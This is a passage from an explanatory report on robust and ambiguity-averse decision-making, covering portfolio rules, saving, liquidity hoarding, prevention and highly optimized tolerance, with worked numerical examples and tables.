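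$$\min_u \left[\, r + w(m - \sigma u) - \tfrac12 \gamma w^2 \sigma^2 + \frac{u^2}{2\lambda} \,\right].$$

The number $\lambda$ measures her fear, because a larger $\lambda$ lowers the penalty on Nature. (Maenhout writes it as $\theta$, but it works in the opposite direction from the penalty $\theta$ in the multiplier version.) Nature chooses $u = \lambda w \sigma$, so it distorts the model more when she has more at stake. Putting this back leaves $r + wm - \tfrac12(\gamma + \lambda)w^2\sigma^2$, and the best share is

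$$w = \frac{m}{(\gamma + \lambda)\,\sigma^2} .$$

Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, derives the same rule from the full problem, in which the investor also chooses how much to consume.

With an expected excess return of 6%, a volatility of 20% and risk aversion $\gamma = 3$, an investor who trusts her model puts $0.06/(3 \times 0.04) = 50\%$ of her wealth in the risky asset. An investor who distrusts the same model, with ambiguity aversion $\lambda = 3$, puts in 25%. Under her worst-case model the excess return is 3%, and a trusting investor who expected 3% would also choose 25%.

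Maenhout's investor always holds some of the risky asset if its expected excess return is positive, because Nature's distortion shrinks with her position. Pathak prefers a version in which Nature can lower the return by a fixed amount, whatever she holds. The two rules can agree at one level of returns and disagree at others:

| Expected excess return | Trusting investor | Maenhout's rule, $\lambda = 3$ | Fixed cut of 3 percentage points |
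|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 6% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 12% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The zero in the last column is the no-trade interval again. Kozhan, in *Multiple Priors and No-Transaction Region*, derives it for normally distributed returns.

### Does fear fade as people get rich?

Maenhout had to change the multiplier version to get his rule. The usual penalty is a fixed number of units of utility, but for an investor with $\gamma > 1$, a given percentage loss lowers utility by fewer units as she gets richer. A fixed penalty therefore restrains Nature more when the investor is rich. Pathak's equations imply that her fear, $\lambda$, is roughly proportional to $W^{1-\gamma}$, where $W$ is her wealth. With $\gamma = 3$, doubling her wealth would cut $\lambda$ from 3 to about 0.75 and raise her risky share from 25% to about 40%. Maenhout keeps $\lambda$ constant by letting the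 penalty vary with the investor's value function.

Pathak objects that Maenhout's multiplier breaks the link to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms because it is not constant. Hansen and Sargent could connect the multiplier version to maxmin because their multiplier was a constant attached to a limit on relative entropy. Pathak's alternative, the fixed cut in the table, satisfies the axioms and still gives an explicit formula.

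In *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*, Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023) largely answer this objection. They start from a constraint on entropy and show that its multiplier varies with wealth in exactly the way Maenhout had assumed. But their proof applies only to an investor who is sure that returns are independent from one period to the next and doubts only their average. An investor who also fears that good and bad years come in runs needs a different rule.

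### Safer wealth that grows more slowly

Fear can also change how much the investor consumes. For the case that matches Maenhout's portfolio rule, Balter and colleagues find that she spends a constant fraction of her wealth each year,

$$\frac{c}{W} = \frac1\gamma\left[\delta + (\gamma - 1)\,r + \frac{(\gamma-1)\,\gamma}{2(\gamma+\lambda)^2}\,\frac{m^2}{\sigma^2}\right],$$

where $\delta$ is her rate of impatience. A lower worst-case return makes her feel poorer, which is a reason to spend less, but it also makes saving less rewarding, which is a reason to spend more. If $\gamma$ is above 1, she spends less. With logarithmic utility ($\gamma = 1$), the two effects cancel and fear has no influence on spending.

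In the example, with $\delta = 2\%$ and $r = 1\%$, the trusting investor spends 2.3% of her wealth a year and the fearful one 1.6%. So the fearful investor saves more, as the consumer with uncertain wages did. She also earns less, because she has moved a quarter of her wealth out of an asset that pays 6 percentage points more than cash:

| | Trusting investor | Fearful investor, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
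| Share in the risky asset | 50% | 25% |
| Expected return on wealth, baseline model | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Spending, as a share of wealth | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Expected growth of wealth, baseline model | 1.7% | 0.9% |

If the baseline model is right, the trusting investor can expect to be about 65% richer after 30 years, and the fearful one only about 32% richer. In these formulas, a larger $\lambda$ lowers the growth rate whenever the expected excess return is positive, because the lost return outweighs the extra saving at every level of risk aversion. Doubt about returns therefore slows accumulation here even though the agent saves a larger part of its wealth, whereas doubt about wages can make an agent accumulate.

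The table holds returns fixed, but when every investor is fearful, prices must adjust, as in the section on staying out. If risky assets make up half of all wealth and every investor has $\lambda = 3$, Maenhout's rule implies that the excess return must rise from 6% to 12% before investors will hold the whole supply. Maenhout finds that in equilibrium fear raises the excess return on shares and lowers the safe interest rate, and that reasonable parameters produce an excess return of 4% to 6%.

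### Doubting some assets more than others

With one risky asset, an investor with $\gamma = 3$ and $\lambda = 3$ makes the same choice as one who trusts the model and has $\gamma = 6$. Distrust has more distinctive effects when it differs between assets. Uppal and Wang (2003), in *Model Misspecification and Underdiversification*, extended Maenhout's framework to many assets, with one level of doubt about the joint distribution of returns and further levels for particular assets. They found that when overall doubt is high, small differences in doubt about particular assets can leave a portfolio badly underdiversified.

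An example with two unrelated assets, home and foreign shares, shows why. Nature incurs a penalty at rate $p$ for distorting either asset's returns, plus an extra 0.1 for home returns, which the investor knows slightly better. Her fear about each asset, $\lambda$, is one divided by its total penalty rate. If $p = 1$, her $\lambda$ is 1 for foreign shares and 0.91 for home shares. With $\gamma = 3$ and otherwise identical assets, she holds only 2% more of the home shares. But if $p = 0.1$, her $\lambda$ is 10 for foreign shares and 5 for home shares, and she holds 62% more of the home shares.

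Correlation strengthens this effect. Suppose home and foreign shares each have an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.5. An investor with $\gamma = 3$ who trusts this model puts a third of her wealth in home shares, a third in foreign shares and a third in cash. If doubt halves the foreign excess return in her worst-case model, she sells all her foreign shares, because that return no longer justifies the risk they share with home shares, and holds half her wealth in home shares and half in cash. Pathak gives the general rule that more doubt about one asset raises demand for another if the two are positively correlated.

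An investor who avoids one doubtful asset may therefore move into another risky asset as well as into cash. This fits the finding, described earlier, that ambiguity-averse Americans own fewer foreign shares and more shares in their employer. Pathak is uneasy about treating such behaviour as good advice, and questions whether an adviser should tell people to keep a lot of their pension in their employer's shares.

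An investor's doubts about her model can even raise the total share of wealth she holds in risky assets, under conditions that Vardas and Xepapadeas derive in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*. Suppose one share has an excess return of 3% and a volatility of 10%, another has 9% and 30%, and their correlation is 0.9. An investor who trusts her model and has $\gamma = 3$ holds 53% of her wealth in the first share and 18% in the second. In Vardas and Xepapadeas's model, moderate doubt can change these holdings to 74% and 2%, which raises the total in risky assets from about 70% to 76%.

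She is still seeking safety, since the volatility of her whole portfolio falls from 10.3% to 8.0%. The share of wealth in risky assets is a poor measure of caution when some of those assets are much riskier than others. The result also depends on the order in which the assets are listed. Vardas and Xepapadeas apply the same error to two underlying shocks, and only the second asset depends on both, so the error affects it more.

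### Estimated returns and results out of sample

An investor would normally have to estimate the 6% excess return used in these examples. If annual returns are independent and have a volatility of 20%, the average of 30 years of data has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{30} \approx 3.7$ percentage points. Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, use this kind of error to build a confidence interval around the estimated mean. The interval is the investor's range of models, and the investor applies maxmin within it.

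With one standard error of doubt, the worst-case excess return is about 2.3%, and an investor with $\gamma = 3$ cuts her risky share from 50% to about 20%. If she uses a 90% confidence interval instead, it just includes zero, so she holds no shares. With 100 years of data, the 90% interval starts at 2.7% and she holds 23% in shares. Her caution depends on a standard error she can measure, so it fades as data accumulate. But she must still choose the confidence level, and with returns this noisy, that choice greatly affects how much she invests in shares.

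With several assets, the worst case lowers the portfolio's expected return in proportion to its volatility. If there is no safe asset, an investor whose doubt grows moves towards the portfolio with the lowest variance. When Garlappi, Uppal and Wang tested their portfolios on data they had not used for estimation, the ambiguity-averse portfolios were more stable over time and had a higher Sharpe ratio than those from classical and Bayesian methods.

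A likely reason is that the classical method treats its estimates as exact. It puts large sums into assets that happened to do well in the sample, and their high returns often don't last. Lutgens and Schotman, in *Robust Portfolio Optimisation with Multiple Experts*, obtain a similar result for an investor who hears from several experts and guards against the worst of their forecasts. The resulting portfolio performed well in simulations that resampled returns on 25 US and 81 European portfolios, and it avoided extreme positions. These tests support worst-case rules as a remedy for estimation error. They provide little evidence on whether real investors follow such rules, or whether a simpler remedy would work as well.

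### When more ambiguity aversion means holding more of the doubtful asset

Gollier (2011), in *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices*, showed that an agent who becomes more averse to ambiguity does not always hold less of an ambiguous asset, even when there is only one such asset and one safe one. He used the smooth model of ambiguity aversion from the previous section, in which the agent gives extra weight to models that offer low expected utility.

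For example, an investor with logarithmic utility divides her wealth between cash, which earns nothing, and a risky asset, for which she has two equally plausible models. Each model gives two equally likely outcomes. The asset gains 10% or loses 4% in the steady model, and doubles or halves in the volatile one. If she is neutral towards ambiguity, she puts 56% of her wealth in the asset.

At that position, her expected utility is lower in the steady model (0.016 against 0.058) because the gains are small. Ambiguity aversion therefore shifts weight to the steady model. This makes her buy more of the asset, because she would borrow to buy much more if she were sure of the steady model, but would want only 50% in the volatile one. A maxmin investor, the extreme case of ambiguity aversion, increases her holding to 89%, where the two models give the same expected utility.

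Her demand depends on whether one more unit is worth buying under the model she fears, which can differ from whether that model is bad for her overall. The two agree under Gollier's best-known sufficient condition, which requires that the models can be ranked by their likelihood ratios. This means that for any two models, higher returns are always relatively more likely under the better one. Shifting weight towards the worse models then produces a single pessimistic distribution that also ranks lower, and a risk-averse investor buys less under it. The example violates the condition because the highest and lowest returns both occur only in the volatile model.

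Normal distributions with the same variance and different means satisfy the condition, which is why Maenhout's investor always shifts toward safe assets. Investors also do so when the better model merely gives them at least as high a chance of reaching any target return, provided that their relative risk aversion never exceeds 1. As with saving, the simple prediction holds when the doubt is about the average but can fail when it is about the spread.

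### Flight after a fall

In the models discussed so far, the investor's fear of model error is constant over time, but flights to safety are sudden. Balter and colleagues show how a bad year alone can trigger one. They set a single limit on relative entropy over the investor's whole horizon, and within that limit the worst-case model can depart further from the investor's own model in some circumstances than in others.

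In their two-period example, the risky asset gains 25% with a probability of 70% and otherwise loses 20%, while cash earns 2.5%. An investor with $\gamma = 2$ who trusts these probabilities holds about 95% of her wealth in the asset. Giving Nature a small budget, enough to lower the probability of a gain to about 65%, reduces that share to about 70%. How Nature uses the budget depends on the investor's risk aversion. If $\gamma > 1$, Nature lowers the investor's prospects most after a loss. The investor would prefer low returns to be followed by better prospects, which would make the asset less risky over a long horizon.

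She therefore becomes more pessimistic after a fall in the market and moves more of her wealth into the safe asset, although under her baseline model the fall doesn't help predict future returns. After a run of losses, she may leave the market altogether. An investor with logarithmic utility ignores future prospects when choosing today's portfolio, so her pessimism doesn't change in this way.

*Robust Portfolio Rules and Detection-Error Probabilities for a Mean-Reverting Risk Premium* finds that fear of a wrong model still lowers the share of wealth in equities, but more modestly, when the baseline model already includes an excess return that drifts back to its average. In *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing provide some evidence from surveys that pessimism moves strongly with the business cycle. That fits the timing of flights to safety, though it doesn't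 show that fear of a wrong model causes them.

### Hoarding that cannot protect everyone

In a crisis, investors want liquid assets, which they can spend at once or sell quickly at little cost. Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008) explain in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* why agents who distrust their models may hoard these assets, and why this can hurt them all.

In their model, a crisis comes in up to two waves. The first hits half of the agents, who then need funds urgently, and a second, less likely wave may hit the other half. Agents know how likely each wave is, but not how likely they are to be in the first group or the second.

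Suppose the first wave has a probability of 30% and the second 10%, and each agent starts with one unit of liquid funds. The average agent then has a 15% chance of being hit in the first wave and a 5% chance of being hit in the second. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be what an agent can spend in each case. The funds must cover both groups, so $c_1 + c_2 = 2$. With logarithmic utility, and if leftover funds are worth nothing, agents who trust these odds choose in advance the plan that maximises

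$$0.15 \log c_1 + 0.05 \log c_2 ,$$

which gives $c_1 = 1.5$ and $c_2 = 0.5$. When the first wave comes, each agent who has escaped it passes half a unit to one who hasn't.

Now suppose each agent is sure that its total chance of being hit is 20%, but doubts how that chance divides between the waves. Under this plan, being hit late is worse because most of the funds have gone by then. Each agent's worst-case model therefore moves probability from the first wave to the second.

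| Probability that doubt can move to the second wave | Chances the agent plans for (first, second) | Funds if hit first | Funds if hit second | Passed on by each agent not yet hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15%, 5% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 points | 12%, 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 points or more | 10%, 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, each agent keeps its own unit. The agents hold no more liquidity than before, but it no longer moves to where it is needed.

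The agents can't all be right to plan for a 10% chance of being hit in the second wave, though any one of them could be. Only half of them can be hit in that wave, so the chance must average 5% across agents. A central bank can see this mistake without knowing which agents are in which group, because it needs only the odds of the two waves. If the agents instead feared that the second wave itself was more likely than they had thought, their worst cases could all come true together, and the bank would not have this reason to call their reserves excessive.

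The remedy is a lender of last resort, a central bank that promises funds when private ones run out. Suppose it promises 0.2 units to every agent hit in the second wave. Agents with five points of doubt still want the same amount whether they are hit in the first wave or the second, so they now plan for 1.1 units in each case. Each agent not hit in the first wave therefore passes on 0.1 units to those who are, instead of nothing. The promise helps these first-wave victims even if the second wave never comes and the bank pays nothing.

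Promising 0.2 to the victims of the first wave would also leave everyone with 1.1, because agents would move their private funds to the second wave. But the bank would have to pay three times as often, so it does better to insure against the unlikely event that agents fear most.

The usual objection is moral hazard, the worry that agents who expect a rescue will hold too little themselves. Agents who trust their odds also pass on more when the bank makes its promise, but they had already divided their reserves correctly by the group's odds. Fearful agents had not, so moving 0.1 from the second wave's victims to the first's would help them as a group even without public money. The same move would slightly hurt agents who trust the odds. Caballero and Krishnamurthy conclude that public and private insurance complement each other in crises driven by this kind of uncertainty. However, the example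 fixes each agent's liquidity at one unit. If agents chose in advance how much to hold, the promise could still reduce the total.

### When dealers stop trading

Cash is also more attractive in a crisis because other assets become harder to sell. Routledge and Zin, in *Model Uncertainty and Liquidity*, trace this difficulty to the dealers who quote prices. They study a single dealer who sets a price to buy a derivative (the bid) and a price to sell it (the ask).

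Suppose the derivative pays 10 with a probability that the dealer puts between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise pays nothing. With no way to hedge, a maxmin dealer bids 4 and asks 6, the two ends of its no-trade interval. If it can remove four-fifths of its exposure by trading the underlying asset, the remaining range is a fifth as wide, and it can bid 4.8 and ask 5.2. But the hedge usually comes from a model, and when an extreme event makes the dealer doubt that model, it goes back to bidding 4 and asking 6. A customer who bought at 5.2 and needs to raise money then loses 1.2 by selling at 4, instead of the 0.4 she would have lost the day before.

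In Routledge and Zin's dynamic example, liquidity drops sharply for short periods even though the statistical properties of the underlying environment never change. An investor who may have to sell during one of these periods has a reason to hold cash, even if she has no doubts about the derivative's final payoff.

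## Controlling the environment to limit what an adversary can do

The investors and households described so far change how much they own, or in what form, but do nothing to make dangers such as wage cuts less likely. Many agents can also reduce the danger itself, as a farmer can build a dike as well as save for a flood. Agents who plan for the worst arguably have a special reason to do this, because once they have made a bad outcome impossible, it can no longer be the worst case they plan for. If so, this supplies a missing step in the argument for unlimited accumulation, which requires a use for resources beyond covering a loss.

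### A game in which the agent sets its opponent's options

The argument is easiest to see as a zero-sum game, in which Nature gains whatever the agent loses. The agent moves first and picks an action $a$. Nature then picks a model from a set $C(a)$, which depends on the action. The agent's problem is

$$\max_a \; \min_{P \in C(a)} E_P[u(a)] .$$

The set of models is fixed in Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, but here the agent can shrink it. Suppose two actions $a$ and $b$ pay the same in every state, but $C(b)$ lacks some of the models in $C(a)$. A minimum over fewer models can't be lower, so $b$ is at least as good as $a$, and it is better if the missing models include all the worst ones. Limiting Nature's options can therefore hurt the agent only if doing so lowers its payoffs.

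An expected-utility agent, by contrast, is worse off when it loses good possibilities. Suppose a farmer's crop is worth between 40 and 100 on average, depending on the model, and a contract would fix its value at 41. A farmer who trusts a forecast of 70 refuses the contract, while a maxmin farmer accepts it. So worst-case planning favours predictable surroundings, even when that means giving up large gains.

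### Four hazards

The argument shows that control is worth something, but not that it is worth more than a reserve. An example made up for this report compares the two. Nature picks one of four hazards, each of which causes a loss of 10. A barrier costs 2 and stops one hazard completely. A reserve of $x$ offsets $x$ of any loss. The agent spends its whole budget on barriers and a reserve, and cares only about the loss that remains.

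| Barriers built, with the rest kept as a reserve | Worst loss with a budget of 6 | Worst loss with a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | Too expensive | 0 |

With a budget of 6, the agent can build three barriers, but its worst loss is still 10, the same as if it had spent nothing, because Nature picks the fourth hazard. Keeping the budget in reserve cuts the worst loss to 4. With a budget of 8, the agent can stop all four hazards and lose nothing, while the reserve would leave a worst loss of 2. A worst-case planner therefore gains nothing from barriers unless they stop every hazard, in which case they are better than the reserve.

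An agent that thinks the four hazards equally likely chooses differently under the smaller budget. With three barriers, it expects to lose 10 a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average, and it prefers that to losing 4 for certain.

Complete control beats a full reserve only when stopping every hazard costs less than covering the largest loss. Here the costs are 8 and 10, but a fifth hazard would make them equal, and a sixth would make the reserve cheaper. To choose a reserve, the agent needs an upper limit on the loss, but to choose barriers it needs a complete list of the hazards. An endless list of hazards doesn't give a worst-case planner a reason to gather resources without end, because barriers don't help until they cover the whole list.

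The reserve did well partly because only one hazard could strike. If Nature can pick two, the reserve of 6 leaves a loss of 14, while three barriers leave a loss of 10. The first two barriers still don't reduce the worst-case loss, but the third now does.

Multiplier agents fall between the two extremes. The table shows how much each additional barrier lowers the loss as the agent evaluates it, using the exponential formula with even baseline odds and no reserve.

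| Agent | First barrier | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the even odds | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Multiplier, $\theta = 20$ | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Multiplier, $\theta = 5$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Considers only the worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 10, so fear doesn't change the value of complete control in this example, but it makes more of that value come from the last barrier. With a budget of 6, the multiplier agent prefers three barriers to the reserve only when $\theta$ is above about 7.4.

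### Nature has no aims

"Nature" in these models is a minimisation used to find the weak points of a plan. It has no goals and doesn't react to what the agent builds.

A worst-case planner treats every hazard like a burglar who, finding three doors locked, will try the fourth. Against an actual burglar this is about right, and three locks are worth little. But a flood doesn't become more likely because the owner has protected her house from fire, and the fire protection still works. For hazards like these, the planner undervalues the earlier barriers and overvalues the last one.

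She can recover some of this value by choosing three of the four barriers at random. If the hazard can't depend on the draw, each hazard gets through with probability one quarter, so her expected loss is 2.5 whatever the odds of the hazards are. As with Raiffa's coin, she has to commit to the draw, because once she knows which hazard is open, her worst case is 10 again. That commitment is somewhat easier to keep here, since barriers are harder to undo than a bet.

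There is also no actual opponent to disarm. Under these rules, an agent gains from controlling its surroundings only when doing so raises its lowest expected payoff. Once the four barriers are up, a fifth would not raise that payoff, so the agent has no reason to build it. If the surroundings include other people, however, they do have aims and may resist. An agent that leaves their reactions out of its set of models will overestimate how much control can help it.

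### Reducing a loss and reducing its probability

Economists have studied a milder form of control, which they call prevention. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich divide it into self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, and self-protection, which reduces its probability. The terms go back to Ehrlich and Becker in 1972. In the example, the reserve works like self-insurance and the barriers are self-protection.

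*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) shows that ambiguity aversion makes an agent want more self-insurance, but often not more self-protection. The paper uses the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, in which the agent gives extra weight to bad models and so, in this setting, acts on a probability of loss $\hat p$ above the plain average.

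A higher $\hat p$ makes it more attractive to reduce the size of the loss, since the reduction is more likely to be needed. For self-protection, let $w$ be the agent's wealth and $L$ the loss, and suppose that effort lowers the probability by the same small amount in every model. Per unit of probability, the agent will pay

$$\frac{u(w) - u(w-L)}{\hat p\, u'(w-L) + (1-\hat p)\, u'(w)} .$$

The top line is the benefit of avoiding the loss, and it doesn't depend on $\hat p$. Removing one percentage point of risk brings the same benefit whether the risk was 10% or 30%. The bottom line is the cost of giving up money. The agent pays for the effort even if the loss occurs, when it can least spare the money, and a pessimist thinks this outcome is more likely. Ambiguity aversion therefore lowers the payment.

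With only two outcomes, this follows from risk aversion alone. With more than two, Alary and colleagues assume that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, that all the ambiguity concerns the probability of one bad state, and that wealth in that state is below the certain wealth that would give the same marginal utility as the other states give on average. If wealth in the bad state is above that level but below the certainty equivalent of the other states, the result reverses.

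In the special case where effort lowers the loss probability by the same proportion in every model, Snow (2011) found in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* that ambiguity aversion raises self-protection. Alary and colleagues sketch the reason. Suppose the loss probability under each model is $h$ times a factor that effort reduces, where only $h$ differs between models. At the effort an ambiguity-neutral agent would choose, the marginal value of effort under a given model is $kh - u'(w-e)$, where $e$ is the effort and $k$ is the same for every model. This value averages to zero over the models because the neutral agent has chosen its best effort. So $k$ must be positive, and extra effort is worth more under the models with a high $h$, which an ambiguity-averse agent weights more.

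Household fire safety has examples of both cases. Replacing a heater that starts fires in 1% of houses a year cuts the annual risk of fire by one percentage point, however much other causes add. A sprinkler that puts out half of all fires halves the risk under every model.

Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, objects that the negative result covers a "restricted, rather implausible, range of situations", because people often pay for prevention long before the danger arrives, such as when they exercise while young to avoid a heart attack when old. They then pay in a period when the loss can't occur, so pessimism about the loss doesn't make the money they spend more valuable to them. Ambiguity aversion acts only through the multiplying fraction from the section on saving. It therefore raises what people will pay for a uniform cut in probability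 if it weakens as they become better off, and has no effect if it is constant.

A numerical example shows how much these details matter. An agent with logarithmic utility has wealth of 100 and may lose 50, with a probability of either 10% or 30%. The neutral agent uses 20% and the maxmin agent uses 30%. For the early payments, the agent also has 100 in the first period. The figures are marginal rates, per unit of money or per average cut of one percentage point.

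| What the agent pays for | Paid when the loss may occur: neutral | Same: maxmin | Paid a period earlier: neutral | Same: maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss smaller by 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability one point lower in both models | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Probability a twentieth lower in both models | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

The neutral agent is indifferent between the two kinds of cut because both lower the average probability by one point. The maxmin agent strongly prefers the cut of a twentieth, which takes 1.5 points off the 30% that it fears. Doubt about the odds increases the demand for prevention most clearly when prevention works best in the worst models.

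Prevention can also be least effective in the worst models, and so make the odds more uncertain than before. Alary and colleagues show that this strengthens their negative result. Partial control has this effect in the hazard example. Without barriers, the agent is certain to lose 10. With three barriers, the probability of a loss could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the odds of the fourth hazard, and only the fourth barrier makes the outcome certain again. Doubt about whether protection works at all has a similar effect. An abstract of *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* reports that ambiguity aversion lowers consumers' demand for insurance when they doubt the insurer will pay.

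An agent that can choose how to spread its protection will concentrate it on the hazard whose odds it doubts. Alary and colleagues give an example in which someone with wealth of 3 may lose nothing, 1 or 2. The favorable model rules out the loss of 2, while the unfavorable one gives it a probability of one half. If insurance costs 20% more than its expected payout, the best policy for a strongly ambiguity-averse buyer pays 0.41 after the small loss and 1.63 after the large one, which leaves him richer after losing 2 than after losing 1. A buyer who trusted the average odds would choose a policy with an ordinary deductible, which never leaves the buyer richer after a larger loss.

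### Investing until the states are equal

*Endogenous indeterminacy and volatility of asset prices under ambiguity* (Mandler, 2013) studies agents who can change what their economy will produce. Mandler concludes that such agents bring the economy to the kink in their preferences, as the section on staying out mentioned, and his model also shows where their efforts stop.

There is a good state and a bad state, and the economy starts with more goods in the good one. Agents can invest today in something that yields output only in the bad state, as irrigation pays off in a drought. Suppose agents will have 10 units in the good state and 7 in the bad, and they believe the probability of the bad state is between 0.2 and 0.4. Each unit they invest yields 3 units in the bad state. For simplicity, utility is linear, and a unit consumed today is worth one expected unit later.

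While the bad state is the poorer one, a maxmin agent gives it a probability of 0.4, so a unit of irrigation is worth $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, more than its cost of 1. One unit brings both states to 10. Investing more would make the good state the poorer one, and the agent would then give the bad state a probability of only 0.2. The next unit would be worth only 0.6, so the agent invests exactly one unit. It would also stop at equality for any yield between 2.5 and 5, although a higher yield would get it there with less investment. An agent with a single probability would stop there only by coincidence.

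Agents who control their surroundings this way stop once the good and bad states are equal. Mandler notes that they won't reach equality if the good state is so much richer that even investing everything would leave a gap, or if they value consumption today highly enough.

With three states, they may stop investing while the outcomes are still unequal. In one of his examples, agents will have 3 in state $b$ and 4 in state $c$, and can invest to produce $x$ in state $a$. Their set of models runs from an even chance of $a$ and $c$ to certainty of $b$. The first model gives an expected payoff of $(x+4)/2$ and the second gives 3, so investment helps the worst case only until $x = 2$. If investment is productive enough to be worth making, they stop there, with 2, 3 and 4 in states $a$, $b$ and $c$. This equalises the expected payoff across models but leaves state $a$ the poorest.

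The same switch between probabilities makes prices volatile in his account. If agents in the irrigation example trade claims on each state's output after they have invested, the relative price of those claims depends on how much water arrives. If slightly less water than planned reaches the fields, the bad state is the poorer one and everyone assigns it a probability of 0.4, so a claim on its output costs $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ times as much as a claim on the good state's. If slightly more arrives, everyone uses 0.2 instead, and the ratio drops to 0.25. Mandler proves that in economies like this the variance of prices stays above a fixed level however small the shocks to output become.

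They also gain a reason to manipulate the market. Mandler reports that even a very small participant can gain noticeably by destroying a tiny part of what it owns. Someone who plans to sell claims on the bad state would like output there to fall just short of equality with output in the other state, because the price then jumps. Destroying output is a real form of control over the environment, but the gain comes from a jump in other people's valuations at the kink, so a seller who completely trusted a single model would seem to have the same incentive.

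## Systems built to be robust that remain fragile

The agent in the previous section could list every hazard it faced, but most designers cannot. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle described how tuning a system to withstand expected disturbances with as few resources as possible tends to make it fragile to unexpected ones. They called this highly optimized tolerance. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle claim that the robustness and the fragility are inseparable in both organisms and machines. If they are right, an agent that puts resources into defences also creates new weak points.

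### A forest with planned firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives the standard illustration, a model forest on a 32 by 32 grid where each site holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold trees afterwards.

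If the forester plants at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a point. When about 59% of the sites hold trees, separate clumps join into one cluster that spans the grid, and beyond that density a single spark can burn most of the forest. The forester does much better by choosing where to leave gaps. Carlson and Doyle's algorithm starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. The trees end up in compact patches separated by firebreaks of empty sites, and the yield rises above 0.9.

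Most sparks in the model fall in one corner, where the firebreaks are dense and the patches of trees are small. Elsewhere the patches are large, because firebreaks there would rarely stop a fire and would take up space that could hold trees. The design therefore allows a few very large fires in places where sparks are rare.

Suppose a patch covering 1% of the forest gets the spark 40% of the time, and its neighbour covers 20% of the forest and gets the spark 2% of the time. Their combined expected loss is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 20 = 0.8$% of the forest. If a single tree grows in the firebreak between them, a spark in either patch burns both, and the expected loss rises to $0.42 \times 21 \approx 8.8$%. In a randomly planted forest, one extra tree makes almost no difference.

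The designed forest is also vulnerable to a change in where sparks fall. If the forester designs for concentrated sparks and they fall evenly instead, large fires become more frequent than small ones. A randomly planted forest doesn't have this weakness, because its layout never depended on where the sparks fall.

Carlson and Doyle stress that the model has little to do with real forest management. They see the same pattern in other systems, such as power grids, where protective relays handle most disturbances but a small fault can still set off a cascade of failures. Alderson and Doyle (2010) make the stronger claim that, in many cases, past failures of such networks were direct side effects of mechanisms that promised great benefits, including robustness.

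### Dividing limited protection

A simpler model leaves out the geometry. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, call it the probability–loss–resource model. Event $i$ happens with probability $p_i$ and causes a loss that shrinks as the designer spends more resources $r_i$ on it. The designer has $R$ units in total and solves

$$\min_{r} \sum_i p_i\, l_i, \qquad l_i = \frac{c}{\beta}\left(r_i^{-\beta} - 1\right), \qquad \sum_i r_i \le R .$$

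The number $\beta$ describes how strongly the loss responds to protection, and $c$ sets the scale. At the optimum, one more unit of protection reduces the expected loss by the same amount wherever it is added, so $r_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$.

Suppose two regions have fire probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and share 3 units of protection, and a region with $r$ units loses $1/r$ if it burns. This is the case $\beta = 1$, where expected loss is lowest when protection is proportional to the square root of the probability. The first region is four times as likely to burn, so it gets twice the protection, 2 units against 1. The expected loss is $0.8/2 + 0.2/1 = 0.60$. A designer who doesn't know the probabilities minimises the worst loss by giving each region 1.5 units, and loses 0.67 wherever the fire starts.

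If somebody swapped the two probabilities by mistake, the first design would lose $0.2/2 + 0.8/1 = 0.90$, while the equal split would still lose 0.67.

The maxmin rule also allows intermediate designs. A designer who thinks the first region's probability is between 0.6 and 0.9 treats 0.6 as the worst case, because the less protected region then burns more often.

| What the designer believes about the first region's probability | Protection | Expected loss if 0.8 and 0.2 are right | Expected loss if they are swapped |
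|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.8 | 2 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| It is between 0.6 and 0.9 | 1.65 and 1.35 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| It could be anything | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The middle design adds 0.03 to the loss when the figures are right and cuts it by 0.19 when they are swapped. A Bayesian can hedge against the mistake too. If she puts the chance of a swap at 22%, the first design and the equal split both have an expected loss of 0.67. Averaging over the two cases gives the first region a probability of two-thirds, and designing for that probability lowers the expected loss to 0.65. The tuned design is fragile because its designer gave the swap no probability.

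Doyle and Carlson make the related point that errors about small probabilities do the most harm, because a tuned design devotes the fewest resources to the events judged least likely. The loss from such an error is at most about the size of the largest event.

### What the data on fires and files can support

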